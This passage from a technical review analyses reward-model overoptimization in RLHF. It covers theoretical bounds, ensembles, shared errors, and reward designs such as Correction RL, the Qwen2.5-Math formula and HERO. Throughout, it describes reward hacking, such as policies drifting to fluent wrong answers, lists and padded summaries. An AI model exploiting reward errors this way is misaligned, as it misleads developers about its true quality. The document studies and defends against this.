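2. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change between two policies. The average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e<sup>f</sup> under the old one.
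3. With f = t(R − μ), this gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The inequality holds for every t, and the tightest version, at t = √(2K)/σ, is Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The second half ignores K and limits the gain through the data:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. About all the others the data contain no information, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average.
2. Any gain must come from responses that appear in the comparisons and are also candidates for the prompt. On average there are at most 2pM of these.
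3. Even a policy that knew their exact quality could do no better than pick the best one, or some other response if they were all below average.
4. The expected lead of the best of these over the average is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The derivation is the same as in the first half, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

Both limits apply at once, so

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

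This holds however the developer fits the reward model, and whether or not the labels contain random errors.

Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes near this ceiling. They use all M comparisons on about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair, so 50,000 comparisons completely rank 316 responses. When K and the amount of data are large, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The same holds with noisy labels, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

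The practical rule is that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one lets the policy optimize beyond what the data support. The probability p stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If p is 0.01, only one compared response in a hundred is a candidate for the prompt at hand, and the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same result. In the table, "useful KL" is log(1 + 2pM) and the ceiling is in units of σ:

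| Comparisons | Useful KL, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 1 | Useful KL, p = 0.01 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9 | 3.0 nats | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5 | 5.3 nats | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9 | 7.6 nats | 3.9 |

Doubling the data allows about 0.7 nats more, since log 2 is 0.69, whatever the size of the original dataset. Without p and the constants, the law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the ceiling by a factor of only √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. Small datasets are therefore less of a handicap in this theory than one might expect.

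Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer can use the formula to see how K should change as the dataset grows, but not to choose K itself. The bound levels off once K passes the useful amount, but it does not fall. It therefore explains why optimization can gain only a limited amount from the data, but not why true quality declines when training continues.

### Testing the law

To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 real user prompts, about a third of them on coding, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each. A 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the gold scorer and labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

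They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. One test used best-of-n selection, and the other reweighted the responses according to the closed-form optimum for training with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any strength of optimization. They repeated some experiments with random errors in 33.6% of the labels.

They fitted four curves to the results, each with a free starting level and slope. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. These are seven of the ten settings:

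| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | exact | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
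| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the other three, the fit of √(log M) was between 0.972 and 0.989.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between √(log M) and log M. Their values in this table differ by at most 0.007, and log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests found no significant difference for the 0.6B proxy in any setting, though they favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two curves are hard to distinguish because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) plotted against log M is almost a straight line, deviating by only about 4% of its total rise. The data therefore support sharply diminishing returns, but the case for the square root rests mainly on the theory.

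The effect of M is hard to isolate for two reasons. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may have come as much from more varied prompts as from more comparisons. Each proxy also trained on its data only once, in batches of 600, so the smallest run made one update and the largest made 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that the number of updates matters less than fresh data, but that test used at most 8,000 comparisons.

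The experiment has other limits. The team did not train policies or use human labels, and reinforcement learning may find errors that selection among existing responses does not. The team fixed all the comparisons in advance, whereas a developer can collect new ones on the responses the policy has begun to favour. The team also used the gold scorer to find each peak, which a developer without one could not do. The experiment measured how high the peak was but did not test whether the best K grows like log(pM), so that rule remains a prediction.

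### Reward models that disagree

If several scoring rules fit the same data, training several reward models should reveal it. They should give similar scores where the data settle the matter and different scores where they do not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this idea as a defence. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. Such a group is called an ensemble, and they tried three ways of turning its five scores into one:

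- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five reward models score answers A and C about Sam's dimes as follows, and that λ is 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and clear | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
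| C: wrong but fluent | 3.5, 2.9, 2.6, 1.5, −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The mean still ranks the wrong answer first, but both cautious rules rank A higher because the reward models give similar scores to A but not to C.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -b\,\log \operatorname{mean}\big(e^{-r_i/b}\big)$$

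where r<sub>i</sub> are the individual scores. A very large b gives the mean and a very small one the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2b). They also point out that five scores are a thin basis for judging uncertainty, since with so few the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design with open models and found that the reward models disagreed where the theory predicts. When a policy was trained against the mean of five reward models, the variance among their scores almost tripled. With 25% of the labels wrong, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. The policy had evidently moved towards responses whose scores were not well determined by the data. With the uncertainty-weighted rule and the same wrong labels, the variance rose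 by only about 20%.

Ensembles also produced better policies, beating the average single reward model in best-of-n selection by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

For reward models with 44 million parameters, more training data raised the final gold score, and ensembles raised it further. An ensemble does not replace data, because it contains no information about human preferences beyond its members' training data. It helps only by making the policy less likely to exploit one member's errors.

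Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's validation loss poorly predicts its robustness. Of five models trained on the same data, the one with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. The two findings are compatible if the loss reflects large differences in data or model size but not chance differences between models trained the same way.

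### Errors that every copy shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, then trained each version five times as a reward model on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy in judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models pretrained from different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, and their disagreements grew as a policy was trained against one of them.

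Reward models that shared their pretraining disagreed less because they tended to overrate the same responses, not because they were more accurate. So ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better. When the largest reward models were used to select summaries, those picked by a single model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining.

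Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models made the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from the training data, so their agreement on those responses is not evidence that they are right.

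Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases. Adding more models doesn't remove the shared error either. If half of each model's error variance is shared and half is its own, averaging five models leaves 60% of the error variance of a single model, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. In one of their tests, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, though noise in the judge they used for comparison may have lowered that estimate.

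Training against an ensemble can therefore still lead to reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, with several language models judging its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, and the reward was smoother than with a single judge. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with one judge. The judges were general language models, not reward models trained on little data, so the result is evidence about shared errors rather than the effect of data size.

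Afrin and Shihab used the same kind of problem to measure how much a panel of judges helps in selecting solutions. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test questions, and five learned judges scored them. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a right answer for 10% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did reliably better than the average. But for about 37% of the questions, at least one of the 32 solutions was right, and checking them against the reference answer would have found it.

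## Correcting scores by the final answer: the Correction RL experiment

A developer who has reference answers can use them during training to overrule the reward model's score before the policy learns from it. Feng and colleagues tested an early version of this idea, called Correction RL, and presented it at the LREC-COLING conference in May 2024. In a small experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, separately on each of eight datasets. Five contain arithmetic word problems (SingleEq, AddSub, MultiArith, SVAMP and GSM8K). The other three are Date Understanding, which asks the model to work out dates, CommonSenseQA, which offers five possible answers to questions about everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions.

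### Making good and bad rationales from known answers

Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write its own rationales to avoid paying for human writers or a larger model. For each training question, they gave the model an answer and asked for a rationale that led to it. The prompt included examples, one of which was about whether a pear would sink in water. The rationale for the right answer, "No", is that a pear is less dense than water and therefore floats. The rationale for the wrong answer, "Yes", states the same facts about density but concludes that the pear would sink. For most datasets, the team generated eight rationales for the right answer and two for each wrong one. Arithmetic problems have no list of wrong options, so the team used a random number between 0 and 100 as the wrong answer.

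The model then read the question and the rationale, without the answer it had been given, and produced a final answer. The rationale counted as good if the given answer and the final answer were both right, and as bad if both were wrong. The team discarded the mixed cases, such as a rationale meant to support a wrong answer that led the model to the right one. A good rationale also had to mention the right answer and no wrong one.

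The team first fine-tuned Llama 2 on the good rationales, then trained a reward model on pairs of good and bad rationales for the same question, and finally ran PPO from the fine-tuned model with a KL penalty. To save memory, the policy, the reward model and the reference policy shared one copy of Llama 2 and differed only in a small set of added weights.

This procedure produces many labelled pairs, but the bad rationales may not resemble the mistakes the policy makes on its own. For the question about Sam's dimes, a natural mistake is to subtract 7 from 9 and answer 2. A random number between 0 and 100 is 2 only about 1% of the time, so the model usually has to argue for something like 73. A reward model can learn to spot such strained arguments without learning to spot a plausible subtraction. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling ordinary attempts and checking which were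 wrong.

The good rationales can also be flawed, especially for yes-or-no questions, because many poor rationales pass the filter when guessing often gives the right answer. *STaR* (2022), which describes an earlier method where a model also writes rationales for known answers, lists this as an open problem. StrategyQA has only two possible answers, so a rationale with no useful content still has about a 50% chance of leading to the right one.

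### Three ways to reward a response

Feng and colleagues compared three rewards for the PPO stage. Let m > 0 be the size of the reward for matching the reference answer.

- **Simple RL** uses only the answer check. A right answer earns m and a wrong one −m.
- **Model RL** uses only the reward model's score r(x, y).
- **Correction RL** gives every wrong answer −m. A right answer earns m or the reward model's score, whichever is larger.

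As a formula, Correction RL is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \max\big(m,\; r(x,y)\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -m & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The paper does not give a value for m. Taking m = 1, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, do for their answer-based reward, the four responses about Sam's dimes earn the following:

| Response | Simple RL | Model RL | Correction RL |
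|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and clear | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B: right and terse | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| C: wrong but fluent | −1 | 2.0 | −1 |
| D: wrong and garbled | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

Correction RL fixes both falsely high scores, such as C's, which drops from 2.0 to −1, and unfairly low ones, such as B's, which rises from −0.4 to 1. GRPO's formula then gives advantages of +1.09 for A, +0.90 for B and −1.00 for both C and D, whereas the reward model alone gave C +1.23 and B −0.53. If the answer check is correct, a right answer always scores at least 2m higher than a wrong one, however badly the reward model errs. Later reward formulas aim for the same ordering by other means, and gates of this kind are still used. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, advises developers to make the reward depend on correctness once a policy has started to hack a reward with several components.

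### Errors that the correction leaves in place

The reward model can still badly misjudge responses whose final answers are right. Suppose the policy writes a fifth response, E: "To find how many dimes Sam has now, we compare what was in the bank with what his father gave him. 9 − 7 = 2, and 2 × 8 = 16, so Sam now has 16 dimes." The reasoning is nonsense, but the final answer is right. If the reward model scores E at 2.5 because of its fluent style, Correction RL gives E the full 2.5, more than twice the reward for the clear solution A.

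In a group of only A, B and E, the advantages would be −0.55, −0.85 and +1.40, so training would make both sound responses less likely and the nonsense one more likely. Simple RL would give all three the same reward and change nothing. Correction RL can therefore do worse than a plain answer check when the reward model scores responses with right answers unreliably.

Responses like E are common. Ding and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model inspect three language models' right-answer responses to math problems, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an answer-only reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed around 30%. In a further trial, they gave flawed responses the same reward as wrong answers, and accuracy on a set of competition problems improved more slowly at first but ended up higher. Correction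 RL cannot discourage flawed reasoning this way, because a right answer never earns less than m.

Taking the larger of two numbers also favours responses that the reward model scores erratically. Suppose two kinds of correct response both deserve a reward of 1. The reward model always scores one kind at 1, but scores the other at 0 half the time and at 2 the other half. Correction RL raises the zeros to 1 and keeps the twos, so the erratically scored kind receives 1.5 on average. By contrast, the cautious ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tested lower the reward where scores vary.

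How much the reward model matters depends on m and on the centre of its scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward-model score in the example lowers A to 0.7, below the floor of 1, so Correction RL becomes identical to Simple RL. Adding 3 gives A and B rewards of 4.2 and 2.6, which restores the reward model's full preference for A. Feng and colleagues mention a loss term that penalizes extreme scores, but their printed formula does not include one. Without the value of m, a reader cannot tell how often the reward model's score exceeded the floor, and therefore how much Correction RL differed from Simple RL in practice.

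Wrong answers also all receive the same score, −m, whether the response is a careful solution with a slip in the last line or gibberish. The reward model might have distinguished between them, but using its scores for wrong answers would have allowed false high scores again unless the team had also capped them.

### Results in questions

Feng and colleagues published accuracies for seven of the eight datasets under all three rewards. The test sets are small, so the number of questions answered correctly is more informative than the percentage alone:

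| Dataset | Test questions | Before RL | Simple RL | Model RL | Correction RL | Correction minus Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 152 | 108 (71.1%) | 114 (75.0%) | 113 (74.3%) | 116 (76.3%) | +2 |
| AddSub | 119 | 78 (65.5%) | 87 (73.1%) | 81 (68.1%) | 91 (76.5%) | +4 |
| MultiArith | 180 | 96 (53.3%) | 137 (76.1%) | 123 (68.3%) | 144 (80.0%) | +7 |
| SVAMP | 300 | 122 (40.7%) | 152 (50.7%) | 162 (54.0%) | 166 (55.3%) | +14 |
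| Date Understanding | 111 | 93 (83.8%) | 97 (87.4%) | 96 (86.5%) | 97 (87.4%) | 0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 1,221 | 849 (69.5%) | 948 (77.6%) | 932 (76.3%) | 952 (78.0%) | +4 |
| StrategyQA | 687 | 418 (60.8%) | 448 (65.2%) | 445 (64.8%) | 454 (66.1%) | +6 |
| All seven | 2,770 | 1,764 (63.7%) | 1,983 (71.6%) | 1,952 (70.5%) | 2,020 (72.9%) | +37 |

Correction RL came first or tied for first on every dataset, but most of the improvement needed no reward model. Compared with the fine-tuned starting model, Simple RL answered 219 more questions correctly and Correction RL answered 256 more. More than a third of the 37-question difference came from SVAMP, the only dataset on which Model RL also beat Simple RL.

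The gains on the two everyday-knowledge datasets look smaller when measured against a Llama 2 model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned to give answers directly, without rationales. That model got 935 CommonSenseQA questions and 448 StrategyQA questions right. Fine-tuning on rationales lowered those numbers to 849 and 418, so most of Correction RL's gain, to 952 and 454, made up for that loss.

On six datasets, the published breakdown shows that Correction RL fixed 397 of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers but broke 154 right ones. The figures for AddSub are unusable because they imply that the fine-tuned model answered only 8 questions correctly, while the main results imply 78. Feng and colleagues cite AddSub as a case where reinforcement learning fixed 59 errors from fine-tuning without adding any, but that example relies on these contradictory figures.

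### Could chance explain the differences?

Feng and colleagues report one result per dataset and reward, with no repeated runs or error bars. They do not mention a validation set, which would have let them choose settings without looking at the test questions.

Scores on small test sets are noisy even if training is perfectly repeatable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model with 50% accuracy on 164 questions, where the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Correction RL leads Simple RL by 1.3 points on SingleEq, which has 152 questions. If the two methods' results were independent samples, none of Correction RL's seven leads would exceed about 1.1 standard errors.

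That calculation is too pessimistic, because both policies answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two such models question by question, which removes the noise from some test sets being harder than others. The result depends on how many questions only one of the two policies got right, which Feng and colleagues do not publish for Simple RL against Correction RL. If it was 10% of all 2,770 questions, the overall lead of 37 questions would be about 2.2 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as unlikely to be chance. If it was 20%, the lead would be only 1.6 standard errors. The fine-tuned model and the final Correction RL policy disagreed in this sense on 21% of the questions in the six usable datasets, but two policies trained from the same starting point would probably disagree less often.

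Training adds randomness of its own, since a second run with a different random seed produces a different policy. Estimates of this effect vary widely:

- *SD-Search* (2026) describes models trained to use a search engine. Over five seeds, accuracy on a 125-question test had a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.8 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, roughly the size of Correction RL's lead on AddSub.
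- *WinDOM* (2026) describes models trained to locate items on a computer screen. Three seeds gave results within 0.4 points of one another on 510 examples and within 0.6 points on 1,530. With so little variation, the leads of 3.9 points on MultiArith and 4.7 on SVAMP would be far too large to blame on the seed.

Like the *WinDOM* team, Feng and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This at least removes the randomness of sampling answers during the test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this randomness for nine reasoning models and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on tests with 30 or 40 questions. They also found that the gains from several published reinforcement-learning methods were within the chance variation of the model they all started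 from.

The best evidence for Correction RL is its consistency. It beat Simple RL on six datasets and tied on the seventh, with a separate training run for each result. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all six untied comparisons only 1 time in 32. Correction RL also beat Model RL on all seven datasets, by 68 questions in total. If those two were equally good, either method would win all seven only 1 time in 64. The same pattern could appear if the team tuned its own method more carefully. Still, the advantage over Model RL is probably real. The advantage over Simple RL is smaller, and one rerun per dataset could change that result.

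### Was it reward hacking?

Feng and colleagues attribute Model RL's weaker results to reward hacking caused by falsely high scores. Their evidence comes from the scores during PPO training on SingleEq. Rationales with higher scores were more often correct, so the scores were informative. But incorrect rationales received a wide range of scores, which suggested to the team that the reward model sometimes rated them highly. Average score and accuracy both tended to rise during training, though not always together.

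This makes it likely that some high scores were false, but not that they did much harm. The team doesn't report how many there were, and on SingleEq, the dataset analysed, Model RL finished just one question behind Simple RL. The same analysis of MultiArith, where Model RL finished 14 questions behind, would have been much more informative.

Model RL's final results do not meet the stricter definitions of reward hacking either. The paper refers to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022), whose definition requires poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a definite threshold: the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. After training, Model RL answered more questions correctly than its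 fine-tuned starting model on all seven datasets, 188 more in total. It improved less than Simple RL, but Laidlaw and colleagues explicitly do not count mediocre improvement as hacking. Accuracy may have peaked and then declined during some runs, but the published results do not show whether it did.

Several other problems could have held Model RL back:

- **Random scoring errors.** Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that errors a policy can exploit lead to a plateau or a collapse, while random errors mostly delay learning. A policy that improves but ends somewhat behind could simply have learned more slowly.
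- **Low scores for right answers.** The reward model may have discouraged good responses, as it does with B in the example. Gupta and Joshi note that false negatives can make up most of a reward model's errors.
- **A smaller range of scores.** Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL penalty β by it. If right and wrong answers typically differ by 0.5 in reward-model score but by 2 under the answer check, the same β holds Model RL back four times as strongly. The paper gives neither β nor the other PPO settings.
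- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** A reward model that learned from arguments for random numbers may judge the policy's own mistakes poorly, however many such arguments it has seen.

Correction RL would help with all of these to some extent, so we can't tell from its success which one was responsible. It also tends to give right answers higher rewards than Simple RL does, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker and could explain some of its lead. A simple control would be to shuffle the reward model's scores among right answers. If Correction RL did equally well with the shuffled scores, its lead over Simple RL would not be due to how the reward model scores rationales.

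### Was the training set too small?

Feng and colleagues call the limited training data for the reward model a "plausible cause" of the false high scores. They did not vary the amount of data for any task. Their datasets do differ in size, however, which allows a rough test. If a shortage of data was the main problem, Model RL should trail Simple RL by less where there were more training questions:

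| Dataset | Training questions | Model RL minus Simple RL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Date Understanding | 258 | −0.9 |
| AddSub | 276 | −5.0 |
| SingleEq | 356 | −0.7 |
| MultiArith | 420 | −7.8 |
| SVAMP | 700 | +3.3 |
| StrategyQA | 1,603 | −0.4 |
| CommonSenseQA | 9,741 | −1.3 |

The results weakly support the expected pattern, since the two largest deficits are on datasets with fewer than 500 training questions. But two other datasets of that size show deficits of less than one point. Model RL beat Simple RL with 700 questions and fell behind again with 9,741. The rank correlation between dataset size and the difference is 0.25, below the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven datasets. The datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and number of answer options, any of which could matter more than size.

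The comparison of rewards would have been more useful if it had included GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic problems like the four small sets but has 7,473 training questions. Feng and colleagues did run their full method on GSM8K, and it raised the number of right answers from 181 to 249 out of 1,319.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ran the closest thing to a direct test earlier, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They also trained scorers using only the correctness of final answers as labels. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, trained a scorer to predict which were correct, and used it to choose among 100 solutions to each test problem. They varied the number of training problems and repeated most of the runs three times. Choosing by score was no better than ordinary fine-tuning when there were few training problems,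 but much better when there were enough. Scorers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer problems than those with 6 billion.

Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a scorer trained on few problems memorizes their answers before it learns to recognize sound reasoning. Memorized answers would not help it score solutions to new problems. Memorization would do less harm in Feng and colleagues' experiment, where PPO reused the training questions. A reward model that had memorized their answers would act much like an answer check, and Model RL would resemble Simple RL. Memorization therefore cannot easily explain why Model RL did worse. If the small datasets were the cause, they would have to have done harm in another way, such as by giving the reward model a misleading preference for a certain style.

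More data did not remove all exploitable errors from Cobbe and colleagues' scorers either. With a 6-billion-parameter scorer, accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to 400, then began to fall as more were added. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

GSM8K is large enough to test properly whether small training sets caused the problem. A team could set aside about 3,000 of its training questions for reinforcement learning and train reward models on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 of the others. Every run would start from the same fine-tuned policy, and every reward model would receive the same number of updates, so that only the variety of its examples changed. The team would rescale the scores to a common range, repeat each run with several seeds, and use Simple RL on the same 3,000 questions as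 the baseline. If small training sets were the cause, Model RL's results would approach those of Simple RL as the reward model's training set grew. If the difference stayed the same, something else would be the cause.

Keeping the reward model's questions separate from those used for reinforcement learning prevents memorized answers from hiding the effect. The team could also keep the number of questions at 1,000 and replace the arguments for random numbers with the policy's own mistakes. If this improved the results, it would suggest that the problem was the kind of data rather than the amount.

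Testing two partial versions of Correction RL would show which scoring errors matter. The first would give wrong answers a score of −m but leave the scores of right answers unchanged, so it would remove only false high scores. The second would raise low scores for right answers to m but leave the scores of wrong answers unchanged. If false high scores are the main problem, as Feng and colleagues believe, the first version should close most of the 68-question gap between Model RL and Correction RL.

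A team could also start with an exact answer check and add errors on purpose. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) does this, with random errors in some runs and systematic ones in others, such as accepting any wrong number close to the right one. Adding errors at the rates measured in a real reward model would show how much of Model RL's deficit each kind of error can produce. In all these runs, the team should record the share of wrong answers that receive high scores. If that share grows during training, the policy is learning to exploit the reward model. If it stays constant or shrinks, that would suggest the errors only add noise.

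## Reward formulas that rank every right answer above every wrong one

Correction RL ignores how the reward model ranks wrong answers, and it doesn't cap the reward for a right answer. Two other designs also use the reward model to rank wrong answers. They keep rewards for wrong answers in a separate range below those for right answers, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one however badly the reward model errs.

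### The Qwen2.5-Math formula

In September 2024, Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Math models with the reward

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

where r<sub>m</sub> is the reward model's score and r<sub>v</sub> is the output of the answer check, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function σ, the same one as in the Bradley-Terry formula, converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. For a right answer the second term is zero, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. For a wrong answer the second term is −1, so the reward lies between −1 and 0. Within each range, a higher reward-model score still earns a higher reward.

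The four responses about Sam's dimes come out as follows:

| Response | Score | σ(0.5 × score) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and clear | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +1.14 |
| B: right and terse | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.77 |
| C: wrong but fluent | 2.0 | 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| D: wrong and garbled | −1.5 | 0.32 | −0.68 | −1.34 |

Training now makes C less likely, whereas the reward model alone made it the most strongly reinforced response of the four.

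The two ranges meet at zero, however, so a right answer may outscore a wrong one by very little. A wrong answer with a score of 8 gets a reward of −0.02, and a right answer with a score of −8 gets 0.02. GRPO also compares each response with the group's average, so a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage even when every right answer ranks above it. Suppose a group of eight contains A, C and six responses like D. The average reward is −0.46, which is below C's −0.27. A gets an advantage of +2.52 and C gets +0.44, so training makes both more likely, even though C is wrong.

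The formula also depends on the reward model's zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. Adding 3 to every score in the example shrinks A's lead over B from 0.20 to 0.11, because σ flattens at high values.

Yang and colleagues largely avoided groups with few right answers by filtering their training problems. They sampled eight responses to each problem and kept only problems with two to five right answers, which left 66,000. During training, the policy generated a group of 32 responses to each problem. If it solves a problem a quarter of the time, all 32 responses will be wrong in only about one group in 10,000.

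The published results don't reveal how much the formula itself contributed. They compare finished models that also differ in their pretraining data and fine-tuning.

### HERO's narrow bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, proposed much narrower ranges with a wide space between them. Their method is called HERO, for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization. For each prompt, it separates the responses that the answer check accepts from those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set:

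$$\hat r = \begin{cases} (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{r_m - \min r_m}{\max r_m - \min r_m + \epsilon}$$

The minimum and maximum are those of the response's own set. The lowest-scoring response in a set has u = 0 and the highest has u close to 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. With α and β both at 0.05, right answers get rewards from 0.95 to 1.05 and wrong ones from −0.05 to 0.05. A gets 1.05, B 0.95, C 0.05 and D −0.05.

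Every right answer scores at least 1 − α − β (0.9 here) above every wrong one. Tao and colleagues allow α and β to be as large as 1, but the guarantee fails if α + β exceeds 1, because the bands then overlap.

Rescaling makes the reward model's zero point and scale irrelevant. The drawback is that it stretches any difference in score, however small, across the whole band. If A and B had scored 1.21 and 1.20, they would still get 1.05 and 0.95. A right answer that is alone in its set gets 0.95, because its score is the set's minimum.

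HERO then multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a difficulty weight:

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\,\sigma\big(k(s - \bar s)\big)$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward-model scores for that prompt, and s̄ is the running average of s over training. The main text gives a minimum of 0.5, a maximum of 2 and k = 5, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. In the example, s is 1.36. If s̄ were 1.0, the main text's values would give a weight of 1.79.

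Tao and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign that a prompt is difficult and very useful for training. A wide spread can also mean that the reward model badly overrates one response, as it does C, and the weight then amplifies the error's effect. The cautious ensemble rules of Coste and colleagues, by contrast, lower the reward when several reward models disagree about a response.

### How often each scorer is wrong

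To justify combining the two signals, Tao and colleagues tested several scorers on 750 responses to 250 math problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The published rates imply that about 386 of the responses were right. The researchers don't say who judged them.

| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
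| Rule: math_verify, verl version | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Rule: math_verify, library version | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

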